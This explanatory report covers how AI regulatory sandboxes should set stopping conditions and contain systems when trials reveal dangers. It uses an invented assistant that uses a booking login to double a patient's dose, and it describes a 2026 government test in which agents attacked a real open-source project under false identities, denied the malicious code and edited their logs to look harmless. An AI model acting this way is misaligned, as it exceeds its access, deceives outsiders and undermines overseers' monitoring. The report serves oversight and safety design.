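# What an AI regulatory sandbox should do when a trial reveals a dangerous capability

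## What a regulatory sandbox is and what can go wrong inside one

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, on conditions that the regulator and the company agree beforehand. The company learns how the rules apply to a product their drafters didn't foresee, and the regulator sees how the technology works before it reaches the market. Financial regulators started the practice in 2016. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's research note for the European Parliament, lists transport, energy, telecommunications and health among the other fields that use it. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to run or join a sandbox for AI.

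Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions from heart patients after they leave hospital, and a national authority has admitted it to a sandbox for six months. Two hundred patients use it. Under the written agreement, testers look for wrong advice about doses, missed warning signs and leaks of medical records. Nobody tests whether the assistant can change a prescription, because nobody thinks it can. For five weeks the results are good. In week six a patient tells the assistant that her tablets aren't working and asks for more. The assistant has a tool for booking follow-up appointments, and the login for that tool also opens the hospital's prescription system. The assistant uses that login to double her dose. A pharmacist spots the entry and cancels it before the patient collects the tablets.

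In this invented case, the company is the participant, the body that admitted it is the sandbox authority, the patients are the test subjects, and the written agreement is the sandbox plan. The assistant's ability to change a prescription is a dangerous capability, meaning something a system turns out to be able to do that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has. It is probably not a serious incident, since that term covers only events that have already caused harm of a kind the law lists. The right next step for the company and the authority depends on the kind of scheme and on what has gone wrong.

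### Four arrangements that people confuse

Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, modelled the sandbox on clinical trials of medicines, as Ahern recounts in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened the first one. A drug trial exists largely to find out whether a medicine is safe and works, but the FCA wanted more competition and aimed to help new firms enter a market whose rules didn't suit them. Ahern sees an "undeniable tension" between that aim and a financial regulator's usual job of limiting risk. An authority that has spent months helping a company towards the market is not ideally placed to judge whether the company's product has just become too dangerous to test.

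The idea spread anyway. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates finance there, has a sandbox. The UK medicines regulator runs one for medical AI, called the AI Airlock, and the US state of Utah has an AI programme. By 2024 Ahern knew of financial sandboxes in 19 EU member states, many with no basis in statute and some without clear operating rules. That gives regulators a great deal of discretion, which is convenient while trials go well, but when one goes wrong, the participant may ask what authority the regulator has to stop it.

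In some sandboxes, the regulator exempts the participant from a specific legal requirement for the length of the trial, usually to see whether the requirement is needed. If the trial reveals a danger, the regulator can simply withdraw the exemption. But the waived rule may have been the one that would have prevented the problem. Commentators and regulators disagree about whether sandboxes should waive rules at all. According to Ahern, more traditional financial regulators refuse to, while others are open to it or vague on the point.

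The EU AI Act's sandboxes are of a different type, offering supervised testing without a waiver. Under *Article 57*, companies develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, according to a sandbox plan. Most participants get no relaxation of the law during the trial, and Ahern thinks this may put companies off applying. They do, however, get protection from some fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), participants may also process personal data for projects in the public interest, provided that they need the data, keep it secure, share it with nobody outside and delete it afterwards. Since the ordinary law applies throughout, a dangerous finding in such a sandbox may also be evidence of a breach.

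When a company seeks advice from a regulator, it describes its product and asks how the rules apply, and an official answers without a trial. The EU AI Act also provides for this, through a website where companies can seek non-binding guidance. Advice reaches far more firms than a sandbox can, but the regulator knows only what the company has chosen to tell it. If the makers of the heart assistant had asked for advice, they would have described a booking tool, and the official would have based the answer on that description.

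Government testing of AI models is different again. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute examines a model to find out what it can do. Many products may be built on that model, and the examiners may not regulate any of them, so they may discover a danger without having the power to take anything off the market. In the EU, the Commission has recently dealt with the makers of the largest models through requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. Three campaign groups complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

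AI companies in the EU can now use several kinds of sandbox, which differ from the FCA's model and from one another in which rules they relax and who supervises the trials.

| Scheme | What it relaxes | Who supervises | Does it expose real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox and the financial sandboxes that followed it | Varies by country; some regulators relax rules and others refuse | The financial regulator | Sometimes; firms test in simulation or on a small scale |
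| National sandbox under the AI Act | No rules for most participants; protection from some fines | The national AI authority, with the data protection authority where the system uses personal data | It may, under a plan for real-world testing |
| EU-level sandbox under the AI Act | As in a national sandbox | The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, in cooperation with national authorities | It may, on the same terms |
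| Sandbox following the general EU recommendation of December 2026 | Specific legal requirements, for a limited time | The authorities responsible for the product | Yes; firms try products in real-world conditions |

All of these are voluntary. A well-resourced company can test its system on real people outside any sandbox, under conditions that the AI Act fixes in advance, or pay a private firm for a testing environment. Ahern notes that the private route lets the company avoid direct scrutiny by regulators. So a dangerous capability may well emerge during a test with no sandbox authority present, and a company that fears what a trial might reveal has some reason to prefer such a test.

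### Harm, capability and a broken test

The doubled prescription looks like one event. It contains two findings, and luck alone kept out a third.

In this case, luck prevented an injury. If the patient had taken the tablets and collapsed, the most urgent tasks would have been to treat her and then find out whether the assistant had changed anyone else's dose. The duties that follow an injury would have come next. Under the EU AI Act, participants remain liable for damage their experiments cause to third parties, even in a sandbox. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance for this, especially since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

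A trial can also harm people and organisations outside it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents such as OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of her remarks to the Financial Times. Consent forms and a cap on the number of users do not protect such bystanders.

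The second finding is the capability. If the assistant can reach the prescription system, it will raise a dose because a patient asks. Here nobody needs treatment and there may be no incident to report, so it is easy to do too little. The EU AI Act requires adequate mitigation of "any significant risks to health and safety and fundamental rights" that come to light during development and testing, and the authority can suspend the testing. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured. But Article 57 contains no test for when a risk is significant or a mitigation adequate, and both sides can easily disagree about a capability seen in only one conversation. Finding out whether it would happen again, how often, and with other patients or drugs requires more testing, which a cautious authority might want to stop.

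The third finding is a fault in the set-up of the test environment. Somebody gave the booking tool a login that opened the prescription system. Fixing this takes minutes, but it also casts doubt on the results from the five good weeks, because neither the company nor the authority knew then what the assistant could access. The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act added a requirement that the sandbox plan ensure "appropriate safeguards are in place". This covers the start of a trial, but Article 57 has no separate rule for what to do when a safeguard turns out not to have worked.

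Making the test environment safer can also hide dangers. Claudio Novelli and colleagues, whose work Marcelin cites, treat the level of realism as a choice that a sandbox's designers must make. A simulated hospital has no real patient who could be given an overdose, but it might also have lacked the shared login. The assistant would then have passed the trial and first encountered an unguarded prescription system after launch. A more realistic trial reveals more dangers but exposes more people to them, and no level of realism both reveals every danger and protects everyone.

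The three findings are easy to confuse, and people tend to settle on the most convenient one. The company fixes the login, the authority notes a configuration error, and the trial resumes. But the assistant is still ready to double a dose, and the next hospital may have an overly permissive login too. An authority could also make the opposite mistake and end a promising trial over a "rogue" assistant when the model only used a tool it had permission to use. In the invented case, the environment fault and the dangerous capability are both real. The environment needs a repair and a second look at old results, and the capability needs fresh testing with the prescription system safely out of reach.

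### The EU rules in December 2026

The AI Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox working. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. Its preamble cites late technical standards and late national governance arrangements as reasons complying with the Act had become harder than lawmakers expected. The regulation also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for AI systems that the Commission itself supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

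Common rules followed on 10 November 2026 in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. Its preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian guide to EU law, says the rules are meant to prevent fragmentation. Authorities across the EU should select participants by the same criteria and use shared templates, departing from them only where strictly necessary. Uniformity matters for safety because companies might otherwise seek out the least demanding authority, a risk that both Ahern and Marcelin raise. The preamble also calls for sandbox plans to specify risk management safeguards, and it makes clear that leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval to sell.

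On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including those for AI. The Commission had proposed it on 9 September without an impact assessment, according to a Dutch government briefing, 1848's *Fiche* (2026). The text accepts temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the recommendation, member states should also have a set way to halt an experiment, temporarily or permanently, when it fails or "could cause harm". The word "could" is useful because it covers dangerous errors, such as a doubled prescription, even before a patient is hurt.

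The recommendation is not binding, however. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, grants that the proposal looks like modest administrative coordination but interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If that's right, sandboxes that waive rules will become more common in Europe. They will operate alongside AI Act sandboxes, which mostly do not waive rules, because the Act leaves other sandboxes under EU or national law unaffected and calls only for cooperation between the authorities.

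Only one of the 27 EU member states had a national AI sandbox running as of May 2026, according to the newest count, in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Ahern's survey of June 2025 also found only one open, in Spain. Five other countries were actively preparing sandboxes, four had declared intentions and 16 had no detailed public plans. (Greece appears in none of her groups.) The count depends a little on what is included. The Future of Life Institute called Denmark's sandbox operational in May 2025, while Ahern put Denmark among the countries without detailed plans. She also mentions the Danish data protection authority's sandbox for AI under privacy law, which probably explains the difference.

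Progress elsewhere has been slow. Finland expected to have its sandbox rules in force by February 2026, but its sandbox bill had still not reached parliament in June, according to Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026). Germany has run a pilot simulation of a sandbox, which its federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

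Spain therefore supplies most of Europe's practical experience under the Act. Its authority chose 12 projects from 44 applications and opened the sandbox for testing on 3 April 2025, with the national data protection and medicines agencies taking part. The projects include facial recognition, credit scoring, a tool for screening job applicants and an AI-managed telephone system for monitoring patients, which is close to the invented case. Supporters of sandboxes have better numbers from finance. According to the Future of Life Institute, firms that completed testing with the FCA received 6.6 times more investment than their peers and waited 40% less time for authorisation. These figures don't measure how many dangers the trials caught or what anyone did about them.

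## Setting the stopping conditions before the trial begins

By week six of the heart assistant's trial, everyone involved has something to lose. The company has five weeks of good results and perhaps investors waiting for the rest. The officials who picked this project over others have spent a good part of the year on it. The patients like being able to ask it questions at eleven at night. All of them can think of reasons why one doubled dose, cancelled in time, shouldn't stop the trial. Some of those reasons may be right, but by then it is very hard to tell which ones people believe only because they are convenient.

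A stopping condition is a fact or threshold, agreed beforehand, that pauses or ends the trial. Before the trial begins, the company doesn't know whether it will need a lenient threshold, so it has less reason to fight for one, and the authority can ask for a strict one without accusing the company of anything. Similarly, the sponsor of a drug trial writes any stopping rules into the protocol before recruiting patients. In many large trials, a committee of outside experts, rather than the sponsor, monitors the accumulating results.

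Stopping conditions set in advance may be too rigid. People writing a rule before the trial know less than those who later see the data, and a crude rule may halt a good trial over a mislabelled log entry. This is a reason to have the rule pause the trial automatically and let people decide what happens next, so that a false alarm delays the trial by only a few days.

### What the EU rules ask for

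Under the amended AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter VI*), a sandbox plan describes the "objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements" of the sandbox's activities. A stopping condition would fit under "conditions", but the definition doesn't require one. When a trial involves testing in real-world conditions, *Article 58* also requires the authority and the company to "specifically agree" on the terms and safeguards, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

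A more detailed list appears in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the December 2025 draft of the common sandbox rules. Under the draft, a plan must cover at least:

- the applicant and its AI system
- a timeline with an end date
- the objectives and the scope of the activities
- the legal requirements under examination
- any processing of personal data
- safeguards, with a procedure for monitoring, managing and reporting serious incidents
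- a plan for any testing in real-world conditions

The list does not include stopping conditions, and its item on safeguards and incidents applies only "when considered necessary and appropriate" in view of the risks likely to arise.

That wording could fail to cover the heart assistant in two ways. Nobody thought the assistant was likely to change a prescription, so the two sides might have decided that they needed no procedure. If they had written one, it would have covered serious incidents, and the cancelled double dose probably wasn't one.

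Both sides should agree the terms of participation before the company enters the sandbox, according to the preamble to the final rules of November 2026, which Europalov reproduces. The preamble includes a general call for safeguards but doesn't mention incident procedures or stopping conditions, so it doesn't settle whether the qualifier survived in the binding article on sandbox plans. An authority can avoid this uncertainty by requiring an incident procedure in every plan.

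The shared templates may make it harder for the authority to add stopping conditions, since any departure from them must not add to the administrative burden. In their December 2026 recommendation, the member states also asked governments to keep burdens low for authorities and innovators, according to The Brussels Times. Half a page of stopping conditions would add little to that burden. The simplest remedy would be for the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which adopts the templates, to include a space for stopping conditions.

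Companies that test high-risk systems outside a sandbox face a firmer rule on this point. The Act's original text, in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, requires them to have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if they terminate a test after a serious incident. They must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Their testing plan must state where, on whom and for how long they will test the system, and how they will monitor it.

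### Why the wording matters

Limits in the plan make it simpler for the authority to suspend a trial. Under the European Commission's draft, an authority may suspend a trial if no mitigation is possible, and it may treat a breach of the plan's "conditions and parameters" as meeting that test. Otherwise, unless the company itself asks for a suspension, the authority has to show a significant risk that nobody can effectively mitigate, and the two sides could argue about that for weeks.

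Vague wording loses this advantage. If the plan only requires both sides to "review the situation" after ten wrong doses, the company can keep testing without breaching it. Allowing testing only while the count is below ten would make it a breach to continue.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, from March 2026, asked the Commission to clarify the differences between three things mentioned in the draft, namely the terms that companies accept by electronic signature, the general terms in the regulation itself, and the conditions in the sandbox plan. Since the draft ties suspension to the plan, a careful authority would put its stopping conditions there and not in a separate set of terms.

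The EDPS also recommended that plans set the scope of any processing of personal data, including the categories of data the company may use. For the heart assistant, this would have meant listing the records the system needed. Somebody drawing up that list might have noticed that the booking login gave access to many more.

Under the draft, the two sides can change the plan only if both agree. This stops a company from loosening a threshold it is about to cross, and it protects the company from an authority that changes the requirements mid-trial. But if the authority forgets a condition at the start, it can't add it later over the company's objection and would have to rely on its general power to suspend.

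### What financial regulators ask for

Financial regulators have worked on test plans for longer than AI regulators have. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* gives three to six months as a suitable length for most tests. The firm should recruit enough customers to produce useful data, choose customers who suit the product, and have safeguards in place before the test begins. Its testing plan sets out milestones, measures of success, the main risks and an exit plan.

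The FCA required every firm in its sandbox to have an exit plan, so that the firm could close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible (*Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, 2017). It also added safeguards for particular products. For example, when firms tested automated financial advice, qualified human advisers checked the software's recommendations. These parameters work well for limiting the damage a test can do, but they are less useful for deciding when to stop, because a measure of success doesn't specify what counts as failure.

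The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* come closer to a stopping rule. A trial ends if a flaw is found whose risks to customers or the financial system outweigh the product's benefits, and the firm acknowledges that it can't fix the flaw before the trial is due to finish. This rule has an advantage over the EU draft's incident procedure because it applies to flaws that haven't hurt anyone yet.

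Both parts of this condition leave room for argument, though. Somebody has to weigh risks against benefits after the flaw has appeared, when the company and the authority both have a stake in the answer. And a firm that keeps promising a fix in two weeks hasn't acknowledged that it can't fix the flaw. The authority can also end a trial on other grounds, such as a breach of its conditions, so firm numerical limits are important here too. The guidelines ask for such limits, for instance on the number of customers or the size of transactions.

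The data policy think tank CIPL (2025) recommends that regulators set "transparent entry and exit criteria" and give everyone in a sandbox a clear role. The table applies this advice to the heart assistant and compares the result with the EU draft. The entries are invented, and a real plan would need a cardiologist's help with the numbers.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the heart assistant | In the European Commission's draft? |
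|---|---|---|
| Users | At most 200 adults, all at one hospital | Partly, under scope and the real-world testing plan |
| Uses | Answering questions and booking appointments | Yes, under scope |
| Trigger: one event | Any attempt to change a record outside the booking system | Not listed |
| Trigger: a rate | Ten or more wrong doses in 250 reviewed answers | Not listed |
| Person who can stop the test | The hospital's chief pharmacist, with a deputy on every shift | Not listed |
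| Care for test subjects if the test ends | A check of every patient's prescriptions, and a nurse's phone line for 30 days | Not listed |
| Incident procedure | Required from the first day | When considered necessary and appropriate |

The person with the authority to stop the trial should also be able to turn the system off directly. If the chief pharmacist has to ring the company and ask an engineer to turn the assistant off, the engineer controls whether the trial stops. The pharmacist also shouldn't need anyone's permission to stop it, and her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the trial finishing. The decision to restart can be slower and involve more people.

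Switching the assistant off can also harm patients. After five weeks, some will have stopped writing down their questions for the doctor, or will rely on the assistant to tell them whether a symptom matters. They need to be told that it has been switched off and whom to call instead. Similarly, the Singapore guidelines require a firm to meet or otherwise deal with its obligations to its customers before it leaves the sandbox.

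### One event or a rate

Some events should pause a trial the first time they happen. If an AI agent tries to break into an outsider's computer system, the authority doesn't need to know how often it does so before pausing the trial. One attempt shows that the agent will do this, the outsider never agreed to take part, and the next attempt may succeed. The trigger should cover failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a firewall that blocks an attack doesn't change the agent.

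Other failures are a normal part of testing. Every system that answers questions about medicines will get some answers wrong, as doctors do, so a plan that stopped at the first mistake would end every trial early. For these failures, the plan has to set the error rate that stops the trial, the number of answers reviewers will check, and what counts as a wrong answer.

People write single-event triggers for the dangers they can imagine, so the triggers can miss the others. Nobody expected the heart assistant to prescribe, so nobody would have written "stop if it prescribes". It is safer to describe what the system is allowed to do and treat anything else as a trigger. The company knows that the assistant needs to write to the appointments calendar. A rule that pauses the test whenever the assistant tries to write anywhere else would have caught the doubled dose, even though nobody foresaw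 it.

Such a rule will also catch harmless events, like a misdirected request to a test server. The plan can reduce their number by defining an event in terms that an engineer can check in a log, such as "an attempt to use a login that isn't on the list". A term like "malicious behaviour" invites a debate about what the system intended.

### What a clean record proves

Stopping conditions based on rates need some arithmetic, and the results are often disappointing. If pharmacists review 250 of the assistant's answers and find no serious error, that doesn't establish that serious errors are very rare.

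If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of finding no error in 250 answers is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. When *p* is 1.2%, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so 1.2% is the upper limit at the usual 95% level of confidence. *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularised a shortcut among doctors for calculating this limit. After *n* cases without an event, it is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/250, or 1.2%.

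An error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 answers. The true rate may well be far lower, even zero, but 250 clean answers aren't enough to show that. The pharmacists would need about 3,000 clean answers to bring the limit down to one in a thousand, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per answer. They would need about 30,000 to bring it down to one in ten thousand.

A sample of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. If the assistant misuses its login in one of every 500 conversations, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 250 will include no misuse.

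Even the limit of 1.2% is optimistic in some ways. It holds only if the pharmacists notice every serious error. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to 1.5%. The answers must also be independent. If the 250 answers come from 25 patients who each asked ten similar questions, they may provide little more evidence than 25 answers would, and the limit could be as high as 12%. Finally, the limit applies only to the kinds of patients and questions in the sample. A plan should specify how reviewers will choose the answers they check, because a company that picks them itself can produce a clean record without misreporting any of them.

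Where the plan tolerates some errors, the two sides have to decide how many should stop the trial. If they accept a 2% rate of minor dosing mistakes, they should expect about five in 250 answers. Chance alone will sometimes produce seven or eight, so a trigger at seven would stop many acceptable systems. With the trigger at ten, as in the table, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% will set it off only about 3% of the time.

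A trigger this tolerant will catch an assistant that is twice as bad, with a 4% error rate, only about 54% of the time. The two sides can lower the trigger and accept more false alarms, or they can review more answers and pay pharmacists for the extra work. If the plan sets a threshold without calculating both the false alarm rate and the detection rate, the authority won't know how much protection the threshold provides.

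### Looking more than once

So far the pharmacists have counted only once, at the end of the trial. An authority supervising a trial with real patients will want to check the count every week, which changes the calculation.

Suppose the sandbox tests the accumulated data at five evenly spaced points, checking each time whether the error rate differs from the accepted rate by more than chance would produce 5% of the time. If the assistant is performing exactly as agreed, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Five tests on separate data would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of raising at least one false alarm. Because each test here reuses the earlier data, the chance is about 14%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this figure in 1969, in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*.

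Medical trials handle the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single look would need, which keeps the false-alarm rate over the whole trial at 5%. In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at later ones. The table shows how unlikely a result must be, if nothing is wrong, to count as an alarm.

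| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.26% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.13% |
| False alarms over the whole trial | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary is 2.41 standard errors from the expected result at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04.

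Many drug trials use the O'Brien–Fleming pattern because it makes it hard to declare a medicine effective after an early run of luck. As a safety trigger, it would stop the heart assistant in the first week only after a result that chance produces about five times in a million, so a version that gave far too many wrong doses might continue for another week or two. Pocock's boundary would trigger a stop sooner and looks like the better choice when the concern is harm.

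An authority might reasonably reject both and accept the 14%, because a false alarm in a sandbox causes a pause and some irritation, while a missed danger may kill a patient. That decision is defensible if the authority makes it before the first week and writes it into the plan. If it picks the boundary in week three, when it can already see the data, it faces all the temptations that the stopping conditions were supposed to remove.

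These boundaries also rely on approximations that work poorly when errors are very rare. If the trial is likely to produce only two or three serious errors, the plan should use exact probabilities instead. For the gravest errors, a single occurrence should stop the trial, without any statistical test.

### From simulation to live use

Testing is easier to justify if early mistakes can't reach patients. The company can start with invented patients, then run the assistant on old cases where doctors already know the right answer. After that, the assistant can answer live questions, with only the pharmacists seeing its replies. Next, patients receive replies that a pharmacist has approved. The assistant answers patients directly only in the last stage, starting with a small number of them. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals also proceeds in phases.

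The UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock has tried parts of this approach. Its pilot phase began in 2024 and examined a small group of products in virtual or real clinical settings. They included a Philips tool that drafts the summaries of radiology reports and SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using approved medical guidelines. The pilot concentrated on problems that the heart assistant would share, including invented facts in outputs, results that clinicians can't interpret, and performance that changes after launch. In October 2025, the regulator announced seven more products for the second phase, including AI tools for taking clinical notes.

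The Airlock is a useful model for the early stages of a trial because it exists to work out what evidence such products need, and taking part doesn't amount to approval. It offers less guidance on when a company should move from one stage to the next, so a sandbox plan needs its own thresholds. The shortcut from the previous calculation gives a way to set them. A plan might require 300 answers on old cases without a serious error before the assistant sees live questions, which puts the upper limit for the serious error rate at 1%. It might then require 3,000 such answers under a pharmacist's supervision, for a limit of 0.1%, before any reply goes straight to a patient.

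With 200 patients each asking three questions a week, reaching the second target would take five weeks. The invented trial ran for that long before anything went wrong, and even a perfect record over those weeks wouldn't have made week six safe. At 600 answers a week, a rate of one serious error in a thousand answers would still produce one about every 12 days.

Evidence from one stage of a trial only partly applies to the next. A simulation without the shared login would have hidden the danger, so the company should connect the booking tool early to a copy of the hospital's systems with the same permissions but no real records. In that copy, the assistant could have doubled an imaginary patient's dose, which would have revealed the danger.

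The choice of experts also matters. The EDPS warned that a sandbox limited to one sector may reveal "only the surface manifestation of a risk" and not its structural causes. A cardiologist will recognise a dangerous dose, but it may take someone who tests AI agents to ask which systems a login gives access to.

If the company replaces the underlying model in week four, the clean answers from the first three weeks came from a system that patients no longer use. The plan should require both sides to approve any new model, new tool or login with wider access, and each such change should reset the count of clean answers to zero.

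## Containing the system and judging the finding in the first hours

When the pharmacist cancels the doubled dose, the assistant is still running. It still has the login, and 199 other patients can still tell it that their tablets aren't working. The engineers will want to find out what went wrong, and the officials will want to know how worried to be. Both should wait, because other jobs come first:

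1. Stop the affected runs. A run is one continuous session in which the system works on a task.
2. Cut the system's access to anything outside the test.
3. Preserve the logs.
4. Search for the same behaviour elsewhere.
5. Grade the finding.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to do this work in July 2026, after AI agents in one of its tests began targeting real people. Its response, described in its *Incident Report*, is the best-documented example so far.

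### Why containment comes before diagnosis

Diagnosis is slow. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but took nearly three months to publish an analysis of why the main model had behaved as it did. Stopping the heart assistant for no good reason would set the trial back an afternoon, whereas leaving it running may let the next doubled dose get past the pharmacist.

A running system can also spoil the evidence. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) also proposes that, in an AI emergency, a government agency first coordinate containment, where appropriate, and then investigate the cause.

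Staff must first do a brief diagnosis to know what to switch off. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found the worst of it. They then stopped all the related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. A sandbox should likewise stop every copy of a system if a few minutes' reading doesn't show which ones are affected, and restart the harmless ones later.

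Stopping the system and cutting its access are separate jobs. Turning off the assistant doesn't disable its booking login, and anyone or anything with a copy of that login can still use it to open the prescription system. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. Ending the first agent's run would not have closed those accounts.

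The logs need copying before anyone repairs the login, because the repair changes the permissions that investigators will want to see. Investigators will also need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the conversation and every action it took through its tools. The hospital's access records are especially useful, since neither the assistant nor its maker can alter them. This material contains medical details, so not everyone should read it. AISI and Anthropic, the maker of the main model in the July incident, let a small number of researchers see the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted ones.

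### Searching for the same behaviour elsewhere

The hospital should check the other 199 patients' prescriptions and everything else the assistant could reach, which may be more than anyone intended. The login may open other systems, and the assistant may have changed a test order or a discharge date.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that were also connected to the internet, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

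Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, through about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and an AI model then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few sandbox participants have this many records, but any of them can make the original mistake of searching only where they believed the system had internet access.

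Searching for actions is also safer than searching for suspicious reasoning. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model had written a justification for it.

### When stopping could hurt the test subjects

AISI could end every run at once because nobody depended on its agents, but a hospital may not be able to stop a trial so abruptly. Suppose the heart assistant also reminds patients to take their beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Patients who suddenly stop taking these can suffer chest pain or even a heart attack. If the hospital shuts the assistant down on a Friday evening, some patients will miss doses over the weekend, and the shutdown will have put them at risk.

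The sandbox should separate the dangerous access from the service. Engineers should revoke the assistant's login immediately, whatever else happens, because no patient benefits from an assistant that can rewrite prescriptions. The reminders can continue if they run without the login, or a nurse can send them by hand. A pharmacist can approve each reply to patients' questions, as in the earlier stage of the trial. If engineers can't separate the two, staff have to take over the service at once, which is possible only if the sandbox plan has already named them and given them a list of patients.

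Some products need a safe state to fall back to. An insulin pump that adjusts its own doses shouldn't simply stop when its software misbehaves, and such pumps usually return to a preset rate. Switching a system off halfway through a task can also cause harm. If the assistant has cancelled an old prescription but not yet written the new one, the patient is left with neither. Somebody should check for unfinished actions as soon as the system is off.

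### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI is a research organisation within a UK government department, not a regulator. Its July test was a government evaluation and not a regulatory sandbox. No company had applied to take part, and nobody had agreed a sandbox plan.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise attacks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

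In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* dates the start to 26 July.) Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation, took 17 of them in nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent targeted an open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, invented people to vouch for it, and wrote to the maintainers under false names. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. A maintainer rejected the code. The timeline of this run, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog from AISI's technical report, covers 34.5 hours.

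On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

An hour is quick, but it covers only the time after the first alarm, and by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. AISI admits that it had not set up live monitoring, which might have caught or stopped the agents earlier. A sandbox authority that wants to know how well a participant's safeguards work should measure the delay from the first bad action, not the first alarm.

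AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. One member of the public was suspicious of the malicious code and ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access.

Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and human experts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI told the public on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely.

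### Why the agents did it

According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish their task, and several conditions made that dangerous. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. The agents had open internet access, and nobody was watching them closely. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that the technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor.

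Schneier read the published instructions and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters.

If they're right, better instructions and a closed network would solve most of the problem. A closed network would surely help, but the evidence that better instructions would is weaker. In some runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and targeted outsiders anyway.

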